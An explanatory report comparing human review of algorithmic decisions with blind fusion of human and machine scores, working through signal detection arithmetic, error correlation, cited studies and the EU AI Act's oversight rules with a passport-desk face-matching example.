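# Human review of algorithmic decisions compared with combining human and machine scores

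## How does reviewing a machine's decision differ from combining two scores?

A person and a computer program can work together in two basic ways to decide, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether two photographs show the same face. In *fusion*, each judges the case without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed or fitted rule combines the two judgements. In *sequential review*, a person (the *reviewer*) sees the machine's output and then makes the final decision. The two arrangements are easy to confuse, but predicting how often the pair will be right requires different information for each.

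Suppose a camera at a passport desk photographs each traveller, and software compares the picture with the passport photo and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how different the two faces look. Under fusion, an officer compares the traveller with the photo without seeing the software's score, and enters her own. A computer averages the two scores and sends anyone whose average is above 50 for a further check. If she enters 30 and the software returns 80, the average is 55 and the traveller gets the check. Her opinion of the software's score can't affect the result, because she never sees that score.

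Under review, she sees the software's score of 80 on her screen, perhaps with a red flag beside it, while she compares the two faces. She then decides whether to let the traveller through, and her decision stands. On her own she would have scored this pair at 30, but seeing the flag may change how the faces look to her. She may go along with it, look longer than usual, or wave the traveller on because she remembers that the software raised three false alarms this morning.

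### The arrangements in use

Each of the two basic ways comes in more than one version, and a further arrangement, triage, can go with either.

| Arrangement | What the person sees before judging | How the final answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging blind scores (fusion) | The case only | A formula averages the two scores, with or without weights, and compares the result with a threshold |
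| Blind votes with a tie-breaker (fusion) | The case only | If person and machine agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second person decides |
| Machine-first review | The case and the machine's output together | The reviewer accepts or changes the output |
| Human-first review | The case alone, then the machine's output once a first judgement is on record | The reviewer keeps or revises the first judgement |
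| Triage | Only the cases that the machine passes on, with or without its output | The machine settles the other cases alone; the person decides the ones passed on |

Research on decision support has concentrated on review. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a survey of 105 experimental papers, sorted 131 sequences of interaction between people and AI systems. The machine went first in 67 and the human in 28, and the survey mentions only one study that averaged independent answers. However, the survey looked for papers in which people actively use a machine's help, so it was bound to undercount blind designs.

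The tie-breaker rule is called the hybrid confirmation tree, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) defend it in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Its running cost depends on how often the first person and the machine disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to ten existing datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, and it required a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases. The second person in these datasets had judged the case without any machine advice. A tie-breaker in a real office would know slightly more, because being called in would reveal that the first person and the machine had disagreed.

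*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the two orders of review with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The machine-first group saw the software's estimated likelihood of every finding from the start, with a red triangle wherever it reached 60%. The human-first group used the same screen with the estimates and triangles hidden. They recorded a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the software's estimates, and could then revise. The paper calls these orders "one-step" and "two-step", while some other papers use "sequential" only for the human-first order. In this report, "sequential review" covers both.

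Triage changes which cases a person reviews. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the software produces a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one with a probability fixed in advance. A single answer takes effect automatically, but if there are several, a person chooses among them. Border systems may select cases by suspected risk instead of the software's uncertainty. The examples on the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page include a system that computes risk flags and refers named travellers for further checks. In both versions, a person's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well they will review the cases they receive, because the software handles the ordinary ones.

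### How to score a judge

The percentage of correct answers can mislead when what the judge is looking for is rare. In the dog X-rays, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. Researchers therefore measure two rates separately. A case is *positive* if it contains what the judge is looking for, such as an impostor travelling on someone else's passport. The *hit rate* is the share of positive cases that the judge calls positive (impostors stopped). The *false alarm rate* is the share of negative cases that the judge calls positive (honest travellers stopped).

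Signal detection theory explains why the two rates tend to rise and fall together. Every pair of faces falls somewhere on a line according to how different the two faces look to the officer. Impostors are further along the line on average, but the groups overlap because some impostors resemble the photo and some honest travellers have aged or grown a beard. The officer stops everyone beyond a cut-off called her *criterion*, which is the amount of evidence she requires before answering yes. If she lowers it, she stops more impostors and more honest travellers too.

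How well she separates the groups is a different matter from where she puts the cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely a group spreads around its average). At a d′ of 0 the groups coincide and the judge is guessing. Nobody can see the line inside an officer's head, but the two rates are enough to recover d′, if both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula:

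d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 93.3% becomes 1.5, and 15.9% (100% minus 84.1%) becomes −1.

The example used from here on has a person with a d′ of 2 and a machine with a d′ of 3. Half of the cases are positive, which is unrealistic for a passport desk but simplifies the arithmetic. Neither judge has a *bias*, meaning that each criterion lies exactly midway between the two groups. The person therefore has a hit rate of 84.1% and a false alarm rate of 15.9%, and is right in 84.1% of cases. The machine has a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.7%, and is right in 93.3% of cases.

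If the person lowers her criterion by half a standard deviation, her hit rate rises to 93.3%, as high as the machine's, but her false alarm rate roughly doubles to 30.9%. Her d′ is still 2, so she distinguishes impostors from honest travellers as well as before, though her accuracy has fallen to 81.2%. A reviewer's answers can therefore change without any change in her ability to tell the two groups apart, and both rates are needed to determine whether her criterion or her ability has changed.

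Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen impostor a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest traveller. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. In the worked example, the person's AUC is 0.92 and the machine's is 0.98. Developers like to report the AUC because it doesn't depend on a choice of criterion. But a border agency can't use it to predict how many people a given desk will stop, because that depends on the criterion in use.

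### Why separate accuracies settle one calculation and leave the other open

If the person and the machine judge the same 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers, and we assume for now that they err independently, multiplying the accuracies gives 785 cases that both get right and 11 that both get wrong. Only the machine is right in 148 cases, and only the person is right in 56.

With a tie-breaker, the 204 disagreements go to a second person. If that person is also right 84.1% of the time, and also errs independently, about 172 of them come out right, for a total of 957 in 1,000. Berger and colleagues write out the general case in *Beyond AI advice*, for this rule and for a reviewer who has already formed a view. With *h* for the human's accuracy and *m* for the machine's, their formulas are:

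Tie-breaker: *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

Review: *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*mr*

Combining two scores requires only *h* and *m*. Reviewing a machine's decision also involves *r*, the share of correct machine answers that the reviewer adopts after first disagreeing with them, and *w*, the same share for wrong answers. Testing the person and the machine separately can't measure *r* or *w*, because both depend on how this person responds to this machine's answers.

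The accuracy of the final decisions depends heavily on how often the reviewer adopts the machine's correct and wrong advice, even when the separate accuracies of reviewer and machine stay the same. A reviewer who never adopts the advice gets 841 of the 1,000 cases right, and one who always adopts it gets 933. One who adopted only the correct advice would get 989. A reviewer who adopts half of the correct advice and a fifth of the wrong advice gets 904, fewer than the machine gets alone.

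Even this formula simplifies review. It assumes that people never abandon an answer the machine agrees with, and that they form a judgement before seeing the machine's. In machine-first review, the officer sees the machine's number first, so *h*, which describes an officer working without the software, doesn't describe her. She may adjust too little from that number (*anchoring*) or use it in place of her own checking (*automation bias*).

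Fusion has its own assumptions. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same faces, simple multiplication no longer holds, and the calculation needs their *error correlation*, the degree to which they err on the same cases once the true answer is taken into account. The blind trial that measures *h* and *m* also measures this correlation, which doesn't change when the rule for combining the answers does. Fusion treats the human judgement as a fixed input that can be measured beforehand, although an officer who knows that a formula will dilute her mistakes might look less carefully, in which case the trial has overstated *h*. In review, the human judgement changes with the machine's output, so the arrangement has to be tested as a whole or modelled.

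In theory, review is still at least as good a design. Meyer and Kuchar use the engineering term *parallel* for separate decisions that are combined by a rule, and *tandem* for a final decision-maker who has her own evidence plus the earlier decision. They cite a result that a tandem arrangement in which everyone makes the best use of the available information always does at least as well as a parallel one. This is because the reviewer receives the software's answer as "additional input", in the phrase of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), and can weigh it against everything she has noticed, whereas a vote reduces what she noticed to a yes or a no. The result applies to a reviewer who gives the machine's answer exactly the right weight, and whether real reviewers come close to that is an empirical question.

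### Why review is the usual arrangement

Much of the demand for review comes from law and policy. Sterz and colleagues cite Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. One hope behind such rules is that people will improve accuracy, for instance by handling unusual cases better. Another, which has little to do with accuracy, is accountability, since courts can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm.

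The European Union's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee "high-risk" systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. An averaging rule alone gives nobody that power. Anyone who wanted to use one in a high-risk setting would have to add a person who can overturn the average, and that person would be a reviewer. The tie-breaker rule comes closer to meeting the requirement because at least one human has voted for every outcome, but the first officer cannot reverse a result that goes against her.

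Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires providers to supply their systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of it. Overseers can be aware of this bias and still be affected by it. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires an overseer to have not only the power to intervene, but also adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and fitting intentions.

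These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, after technical standards were delayed. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Systems meant for public authorities that are already in service before the relevant date have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

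Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out of a database without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The passport desk falls outside the requirement anyway, because the wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who he or she claims to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives a similar example, a roadside check of a live fingerprint against the one stored on an identity card.

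Two separate verifications are not necessarily fusion, because the rule allows both people to see the machine's match before judging it, even if they work independently of each other. The rule also covers only the matches that the system reports, so the two people can catch a false alarm but never see a face that the software fails to match.

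## How accurate can a combination of independent scores be?

Every score for how different two faces look contains some error. Poor light on one cheek may mislead the officer, and the software may misplace the corner of an eye. When these errors are unrelated, they often go in opposite directions, so adding the scores cancels part of the error. The real difference between the faces moves both scores in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel. Two noisy scores combined can therefore be more accurate than one, and signal detection theory provides a way to calculate by how much.

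### The best weights for two independent scores

Suppose that each judge's scores are on a scale where the standard deviation within each group of travellers is 1 point. Impostors then score 2 points higher than honest travellers on the officer's scale (her d′ is 2) and 3 points higher on the software's. If a computer adds the two scores, the groups are 5 points apart on the total. The spread grows more slowly, because independent errors combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle: √(1² + 1²) is 1.41, not 2. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the sensitivity of the sum. The average has the same sensitivity, since halving every total doesn't change how well the groups separate. With dH for the human's d′ and dA for the machine's:

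Equal weighting: d′ = (dH + dA)/√2

In the running example, this comes to 3.54. With a criterion midway between the groups, the combined score classifies 96.1% of cases correctly, compared with 93.3% for the machine alone.

A point on the software's scale is stronger evidence than a point on the officer's, though, and should count for more. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, each point moves the logarithm of the odds by exactly that judge's d′, and for independent evidence these amounts add up. Take a traveller whose score from the officer lies half a point on the honest side of her midpoint, while the software's lies 1.5 points on the suspicious side of its own. The officer's score contributes 2 × −0.5 = −1, and the software's 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The total is 3.5, so if half of all travellers are impostors, the odds are about 33 to 1 that this one is. The best rule therefore multiplies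 each score by its judge's d′ before adding. The gap between the groups becomes 2² + 3² = 13 and the spread √13, which leaves:

Best weighting: d′ = √(dH² + dA²)

That is 3.61, or 96.4% correct. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calls the two rules "uniform weighting" and "optimal weighting" and uses them as benchmarks for people working with an automated aid.

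Equal weights lose little accuracy here because the two judges' d′ values are not far apart. The loss grows as the gap widens, and once the weaker judge's d′ is below about 41% of the stronger one's, the average is less accurate than the stronger judge alone. With this machine, that applies to any officer whose d′ is under 1.24. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* reports a similar threshold in pairs of people who made decisions together. The 14 pairs in which the weaker member was more than 40% as sensitive as the stronger did better than their stronger member, and the five more unequal pairs did worse.

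These gains depend on graded scores. If the officer and the software return only yes or no, a weighted vote cannot be more accurate than the better of the two, because the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021, *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*). Stopping only the travellers whom both would stop reduces the false alarm rate to 1.1%, but the hit rate falls to 78.5% and overall accuracy to 88.7%. This rule makes more sense where impostors are rare and most errors are false alarms.

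### What error correlation does

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, describe independence as an idealised baseline in which neither party has access to the other's output. Hiding the outputs isn't enough to produce it, however. An officer and a program that never see each other's scores may still be looking at the same blurred photo, and the blur can mislead both. The error correlation, written ρ ("rho"), measures this overlap as the correlation between the two scores among travellers of the same kind, all honest or all impostors. The two formulas become:

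Best weighting: d′² = (dH² + dA² − 2ρ·dH·dA)/(1 − ρ²)

Equal weighting: d′ = (dH + dA)/√(2(1 + ρ))

The best weights also change. The weight on the person's score is now proportional to dH − ρ·dA, and the weight on the machine's score is proportional to dA − ρ·dH. The results for the officer and the software are as follows.

| Error correlation | Weight on the person's score for each 1.00 on the machine's | d′ with the best weights | d′ with equal weights |
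|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 3.61 (96.4% correct) | 3.54 (96.1%) |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 3.32 (95.2%) | 3.23 (94.7%) |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 3.12 (94.1%) | 2.99 (93.2%) |
| 0.67 | 0 | 3.00 (93.3%) | 2.74 (91.5%) |
| 0.8 | −0.29 | 3.07 (93.8%) | 2.64 (90.6%) |

At a correlation of 0.4 most of the gain has gone, and a plain average is slightly worse than the machine alone.

At a correlation of 0.67 (2/3, or dH/dA), the best rule ignores the officer, even though she is right 84% of the time. Among travellers of one kind, a software score 1 point above average predicts an officer's score ρ points above average. Subtracting this prediction from her score leaves only the part that is new, which differs between honest travellers and impostors by dH − ρ·dA on average. At a correlation of 0.4 the difference is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points, so she still adds something. At 2/3 it is zero, so the new part of her score does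 not help tell the two groups apart. The same would be true of an officer who read the software's score through a smudged screen and reported what she saw, because she would often be right but all her accuracy would come from the software.

Past that point, accuracy slowly rises again because the weight on the officer's score turns negative. A high score from her is now mainly a sign of whatever misleads both judges, such as the blur, so the rule subtracts part of her score to correct the software's. Few agencies would want to tell an officer that her suspicion lowers the combined score. A negative weight is also risky because it relies on a precise estimate of the correlation.

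By the same formula, the officer adds less as the machine improves. If her d′ stays at 2 and the correlation at 0.4, she adds only about 0.02 to the machine's d′ when it is 4, and nothing when it reaches 5.

### Measured correlations between people and machines

The value of 0.4 is close to what Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) found for people and image-recognition networks in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each at four strengths, making 4,800 images. They had 145 people make 28,997 classifications and rate their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five well-known networks classified the same images, with each network tested in versions that had different amounts of extra training on distorted pictures.

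These answers are hard to correlate directly because a network returns a probability for each of the 16 categories, while a person names one category and says how sure she is. The Bayesian model therefore assumes that, for every image, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every category. The score for the true category is higher on average, and the two sets of scores are correlated. The person's label usually matches her highest hidden score, with some randomness, and her confidence rating depends on which of three ranges the score for that label falls into. The researchers fitted the person's and machine's abilities, the ranges and the correlation together on images with known answers, then used the fitted model to infer the answers to other images.

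The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Some distorted pictures that at most one of six people could identify were easy for the networks, while others were easy for people and hard for the networks. These figures come from online volunteers and an older generation of image networks, so a border agency couldn't assume they apply to its own staff and software.

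Steyvers and colleagues call a mixed pair complementary if it is more accurate than two people and also more accurate than two machines. This definition suits an organisation deciding whether to add a person or a machine as a second judge. Elsewhere, complementarity means that the pair is more accurate than either member alone. The paper's formula for the strength of a mixed pair has the same form as the best-weighting formula above. For two equally able judges of the same kind, it reduces to d′ × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

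The running example fails this test. If scores correlate at 0.4 between officer and software and at 0.7 within each kind, the mixed pair has a d′ of 3.12, compared with 2.17 for two officers and 3.25 for two equally good programs. Adding the officer to one program improves accuracy, but adding a second program would improve it more. For the mixed pair to pass, the officer would need a d′ between about 2.4 and 3.8. Above that range, two officers would do better than the mixed pair.

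The experiment showed a similarly narrow band. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs did best only where person and machine performed at similar levels, and a person paired with AlexNet, one of the five networks, did not always beat two people. According to the theory, the band would widen but still be limited if person and machine were uncorrelated. Within the band, a machine slightly worse than people can be a better partner for a person than a second person is, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

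Confidence information made the combination more accurate. With both the people's confidence ratings and the machines' probabilities, the combination was right on 93.3% of the least distorted images and 74.8% of the most distorted. Without the people's ratings, these figures fell to 92.8% and 73.8%, and without the machines' probabilities, to 91.1% and 70.1%. A person can give a three-level rating in a moment, so even the smaller gain takes little effort.

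### Combining a label with probabilities

Many workplaces record only the person's answer. Kerrigan and colleagues combine such an answer with a machine's probabilities by means of a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true category. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(truth is *j*, given that the person says *i*) ∝ P(person says *i* when the truth is *j*) × machine's probability for *j*

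In the table for the passport desk, the officer says "impostor" for 84.1% of impostors and 15.9% of honest travellers, so that answer multiplies the odds of an impostor by 5.3. If the software puts the probability of an impostor at 10%, that answer raises it to 37% and the traveller goes through; if the software puts it at 30%, it rises to 69% and the traveller gets the check. Her answer can change the outcome only when the software's probability is between 15.9% and 84.1%. With independent errors, this method is right in 95.6% of cases, compared with 96.4% when she also gives a graded score, so her label alone preserves most of the benefit.

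The machine's probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% are positive. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Kerrigan and colleagues correct this with a single adjustment that spreads the probabilities out. In one of their examples, a person mistook a bear for a dog, while a network gave "bear" a probability of 86%, or 78% after correction. The combined answer was still "bear", at 74%. On distorted images of the kind used in the later Bayesian study, the error rate was 11.1% for one network, 9.99% for people and 6.62% for the combination. On a second set of images, the error rates were 6.10%, 4.62% and 2.85%, respectively.

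As few as ten labelled images were enough to fit the method. Ten images are too few to estimate all 256 entries in a 16-category table, so the researchers started from a table in which the person is usually right and adjusted it using the data.

The multiplication is valid only if the person and the machine err independently. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. If both rely on the same features of an image, the rule counts those features twice and the combined probability becomes too extreme. If the machine already makes perfect use of the image, a person who sees nothing else can't add information, but the formula still shifts the probability whenever she answers.

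The researchers tested this by varying a network's calibration. On the distorted photographs, which both the people and the network saw, the best-calibrated network never produced the best combination. They then used photographs of skin lesions and replaced the human with simulated judges. When the judge knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's position on the body, the best-calibrated network produced the best combination. With a copy of the network as the judge, the combination was most accurate when the network was worst calibrated. The combination benefits fully from good machine calibration only when the person has different information.

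Combining the scores loses the person's own calibration in either case. An officer may be nearly infallible with sharp photos and little better than chance with blurred ones, and may know which are which. A confusion matrix averages over both, so her answer gets the same weight each time. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, one label can't convey how sure she was entitled to be. Asking several people about the same case would recover some of that information.

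### Weighting by confidence

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person's confidence but replaces the Bayesian model with logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each judge contributes one number per case. Its size is the judge's confidence, and its sign shows which of the two options the judge chose. The regression multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. It fits all the weights together, on cases that every judge has answered, so a judge who mostly repeats another's evidence gets less weight. The confusion-matrix method doesn't adjust for this repetition.

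They tried it on a task where language models outperform experts. Participants saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with its real results and one that GPT-4 had altered, and had to pick the real one. The data were 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists on 100 abstracts, plus the answers of three Llama 2 models of different sizes. Each model's choice was the version it could predict better, and its confidence was the difference in predictability between the two. Adding the human answers improved every team of one, two or three models.

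When the researchers gave every judgment the same confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high. But dropping confidence did no harm on the distorted photographs, so its value has to be measured for each task. The regression was also more accurate than the Bayesian model on the abstracts, and it ran in seconds rather than the 12 to 13 days the Bayesian model would have taken.

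Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the researchers avoided the strongest models available because people can add little to a far superior model. The result shows that people can improve the accuracy of a model somewhat better than they are, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger language models of 2026.

### Why separate track records are not enough

All these methods learn from cases where the human's answer, the machine's answer and the truth are all known. An agency without such data could average the officer's and the software's probabilities, or follow whichever is more confident, but either rule can be less accurate than both the officer and the software, even if both are well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is true of any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, unless the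 rule in effect always follows the officer or always follows the software.

A contrived example with 100 travellers, 30 of them impostors, shows how this can happen.

| Travellers | Truth | Officer's probability of an impostor | Software's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Impostors | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 15 | Impostors | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | Honest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60 | Honest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

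Both judges are perfectly calibrated. The officer gives 25 travellers a 60% chance of being impostors, and 15 of them are. The officer gives the other 75 a 20% chance, and 15 of them are. The software's totals are the same. If each judge stops everyone scored above 50%, each is right about 75 travellers. Applying the same threshold to the average of their scores gives the right result for only 60, because it lets every impostor through and stops ten honest people. Someone who had seen the table could separate the two groups perfectly by stopping travellers whenever the judges disagree, but that rule can't be worked out from the judges' separate records.

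The theorem has one exception, which is when a calibrated judge is completely certain. That judge is then always right, so overriding the other judge is safe. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the judge may be right less than 95% of the time in cases where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues identify two more general ways to avoid the theorem's limit, which are independent errors and data on how the two judges' answers jointly relate to the truth. Nobody can guarantee that a person's errors and a machine's are independent, so they recommend using the data.

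Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how they relate to the machine's, but has only a lower limit for how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. She can still be sure of gaining from the machine's forecasts if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only when that lower limit is high enough, or her own forecasts are poor enough, to outweigh the correlation. In that case, the argument for using the machine's forecasts is close to an argument for replacing her.

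They then measured the correlation between the errors in human forecasts and those in forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. The higher figure probably overstates how much information people and models share, because each error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast. Two people who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors. Instructing the models to reason differently from people rarely helped. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task, when the models were told to argue against the obvious answer on the social science experiments.

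### What fusion needs in practice

Fusion needs a blind human score on every case, so unlike triage it saves no human labour. The score should include at least a rough confidence rating. Ideally, the weights would also differ between officers. But Steyvers and colleagues had too few answers from each of their 145 participants to do this, so they gave them all the same parameters. An agency with high staff turnover would also have too few scores from each officer.

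It also needs cases with known answers that both judges have scored. Wrongly assuming independence can still work fairly well. An agency that knew both d′ values and made this assumption would weight the scores 2 to 3, and at a true correlation of 0.4 it would get a d′ of 3.08, close to the best possible 3.12. Above a correlation of about 0.48, however, the same weights give a worse result than the machine alone, and the agency would need joint data to discover this. (When people wrongly assume independence in their heads, researchers call it *correlation neglect*.) Such data are hard to collect at passport control, because ten labelled travellers will almost certainly include no impostor and the agency seldom learns about the impostors it let through. A trial with staged impostors would supply the answers, provided that the staged impostors resemble real ones.

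Finally, the pattern of errors has to stay stable after the agency has fitted the weights. A software update or a new camera can change the machine's sensitivity and its correlation with the officers. Suppose the agency has set the best weights for the running example at a correlation of 0.4, and new lighting then cuts the software's d′ from 3 to 1. The old weights still give the software more weight than the officer, so the combined d′ falls to 1.45, below the 2 that the officer achieves alone. The formula would still produce scores as before, so the agency would notice the drop only if it kept checking those scores against known answers.

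## How is sequential review modelled, and do people behave as the model says?

In human review, the officer weighs her own score and the machine's in her head, but many systems show her only whether a case was flagged. A model of review therefore has to describe how a person uses the machine's yes-or-no answer and how accurate her decisions then are.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) credits Pollack and Madans with the first study of people and automation as a team of detectors. Meyer and Kuchar take the formula for the best weighting of independent scores from Pollack and Madans's 1964 paper, *On the Performance of a Combination of Detectors*. Pollack and Madans also proposed two rules for detectors that return only yes or no. Under the first, the team answers yes only when both detectors do, and under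 the second, it answers yes when at least one does. When they tested people with an automated aid, sensitivity was lower than both rules predict.

Those rules suit a panel that votes, but a control-room operator hears an alarm, looks at the dials and then decides. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement by treating the operator and the automated monitor as two noisy channels whose errors partly overlap. They found that the whole system's performance depends heavily on how the machine's alarm criterion interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. They also showed that the criterion designers usually choose, which gives the machine the best hit and false alarm rates on its own, is not the best one for the team.

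To see why, suppose the officer at the passport desk is busy and looks only at travellers whom the software flags, but weighs each flag perfectly. When the criterion is set where the software alone is most accurate, midway between the two groups, the desk is right in 94.1% of cases. If the agency lowers the criterion by a quarter of a standard deviation, the software flags more people and its accuracy falls from 93.3% to 92.7%. But the desk's accuracy rises to 94.3%, because the officer can clear an honest traveller who was flagged but never sees an impostor who wasn't.

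Wickens and Colcombe cite a result from Sorkin and Woods that a person working with a machine can outperform the person alone only when the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. But in Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments with student pilots, an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss improved the pilots' accuracy and flying, even though it made them comply less often. They concluded that alerts that tend to miss events do more harm than alerts that tend to give false alarms.

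### Where the reviewer should put her criterion

Also in 1985, Robinson and Sorkin published *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection*, which Bartlett and McCarley describe as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. In the *contingent criterion model*, the machine answers first, and the officer sets her criterion according to its answer. After a flag she requires less evidence to stop the traveller, and without one she requires more. The two faces look as different to her as they would without the software, so her d′ is still 2. The model does not account for changes in how carefully she looks.

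The ideal criterion follows from the odds. When half of all travellers are impostors, 93.3% of those whom the software flags are impostors and 6.7% are honest. The online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the rule for an officer who minds both kinds of error equally:

β = [1 − P(impostor, given the machine's answer)] / P(impostor, given the machine's answer)

β ("beta") is the strength of evidence at which she should switch from letting the traveller through to stopping him. It is a ratio, namely how much more typical the evidence is of an impostor than of an honest traveller. After a flag, β is 6.7/93.3, or 0.072. She should therefore stop a flagged traveller even if the faces look 13 times more typical of an honest person, and give way only when that ratio passes 14. If there is no flag, β is about 14 in the other direction.

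To turn this ratio into a position on the officer's line, recall that each standard deviation of her evidence moves the logarithm of the odds by d′. Dividing by d′ therefore gives the distance of the criterion from the midpoint:

Criterion = ln(β)/d′

After a flag this is −2.64/2, or −1.32, so the criterion moves 1.32 standard deviations towards stopping people. Without a flag it moves the same distance the other way. An officer who is worse at the task should shift her criterion further. With a d′ of 1 she would have to move it by 2.64, because a standard deviation of her evidence would count for only half as much.

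The last step is to mix the cases in which the software was right with those in which it was wrong. Φ is the reverse of z, and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share:

Team hit rate = machine's hit rate × Φ(d′/2 − criterion after a flag) + (1 − machine's hit rate) × Φ(d′/2 − criterion without a flag)

Team false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × Φ(−d′/2 − criterion after a flag) + (1 − machine's false alarm rate) × Φ(−d′/2 − criterion without a flag)

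The software flags 93.3% of impostors, and the officer stops 99.0% of those. It misses the other 6.7%, and she stops 37.5% of those on her own evidence, which gives the team a hit rate of 94.9%. Among honest travellers, she stops 62.5% of the few the software flags and 1.0% of the rest, a false alarm rate of 5.1%. The team is right in 94.9% of cases and has a d′ of 3.27.

Few travellers at real passport desks are impostors, and missing one is worse than delaying an honest traveller. Meyer and Kuchar account for this by using the true share of positives and multiplying β by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If one traveller in 100 is an impostor, a flag raises the probability only to 12%. An officer who considers both errors equally bad should then keep her criterion 0.98 above the midpoint even after a flag. But if the agency considers a missed impostor 99 times as bad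 as a needless stop, the two adjustments cancel, and the criteria, hit rate and false alarm rate are the same as those above. The distance between the criterion after a flag and the criterion without one should be 2.64 whatever the share of positives and the relative harm of the errors, because it depends only on how informative the software is and on the officer's d′.

### What too small or too large a shift costs

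Few officers could work out a logarithm while travellers wait, so they may get the shift wrong. The same two formulas give the effect of a wrong shift. The results below are for 1,000 travellers, half of them impostors.

| Shift in each direction | Right answers among the 933 cases the software gets right | Right answers among the 67 it gets wrong | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the software) | 785 | 56 | 84.1% | 2.00 |
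| 0.66 (half the ideal) | 888 | 42 | 93.0% | 2.95 |
| 1.32 (the ideal) | 924 | 25 | 94.9% | 3.27 |
| 2.64 (twice the ideal) | 933 | 3 | 93.6% | 3.05 |
| Unlimited (always copies the software) | 933 | 0 | 93.3% | 3.00 |

As the shift grows, the team's accuracy rises from the person's level to a peak and then falls to the machine's level. Meyer and Kuchar found this pattern for machines of varying quality. Under-reliance brought the team's performance closer to the person's, and over-reliance brought it closer to the machine's. They also found that the team outperforms both the person and the machine only within a narrow range of trust.

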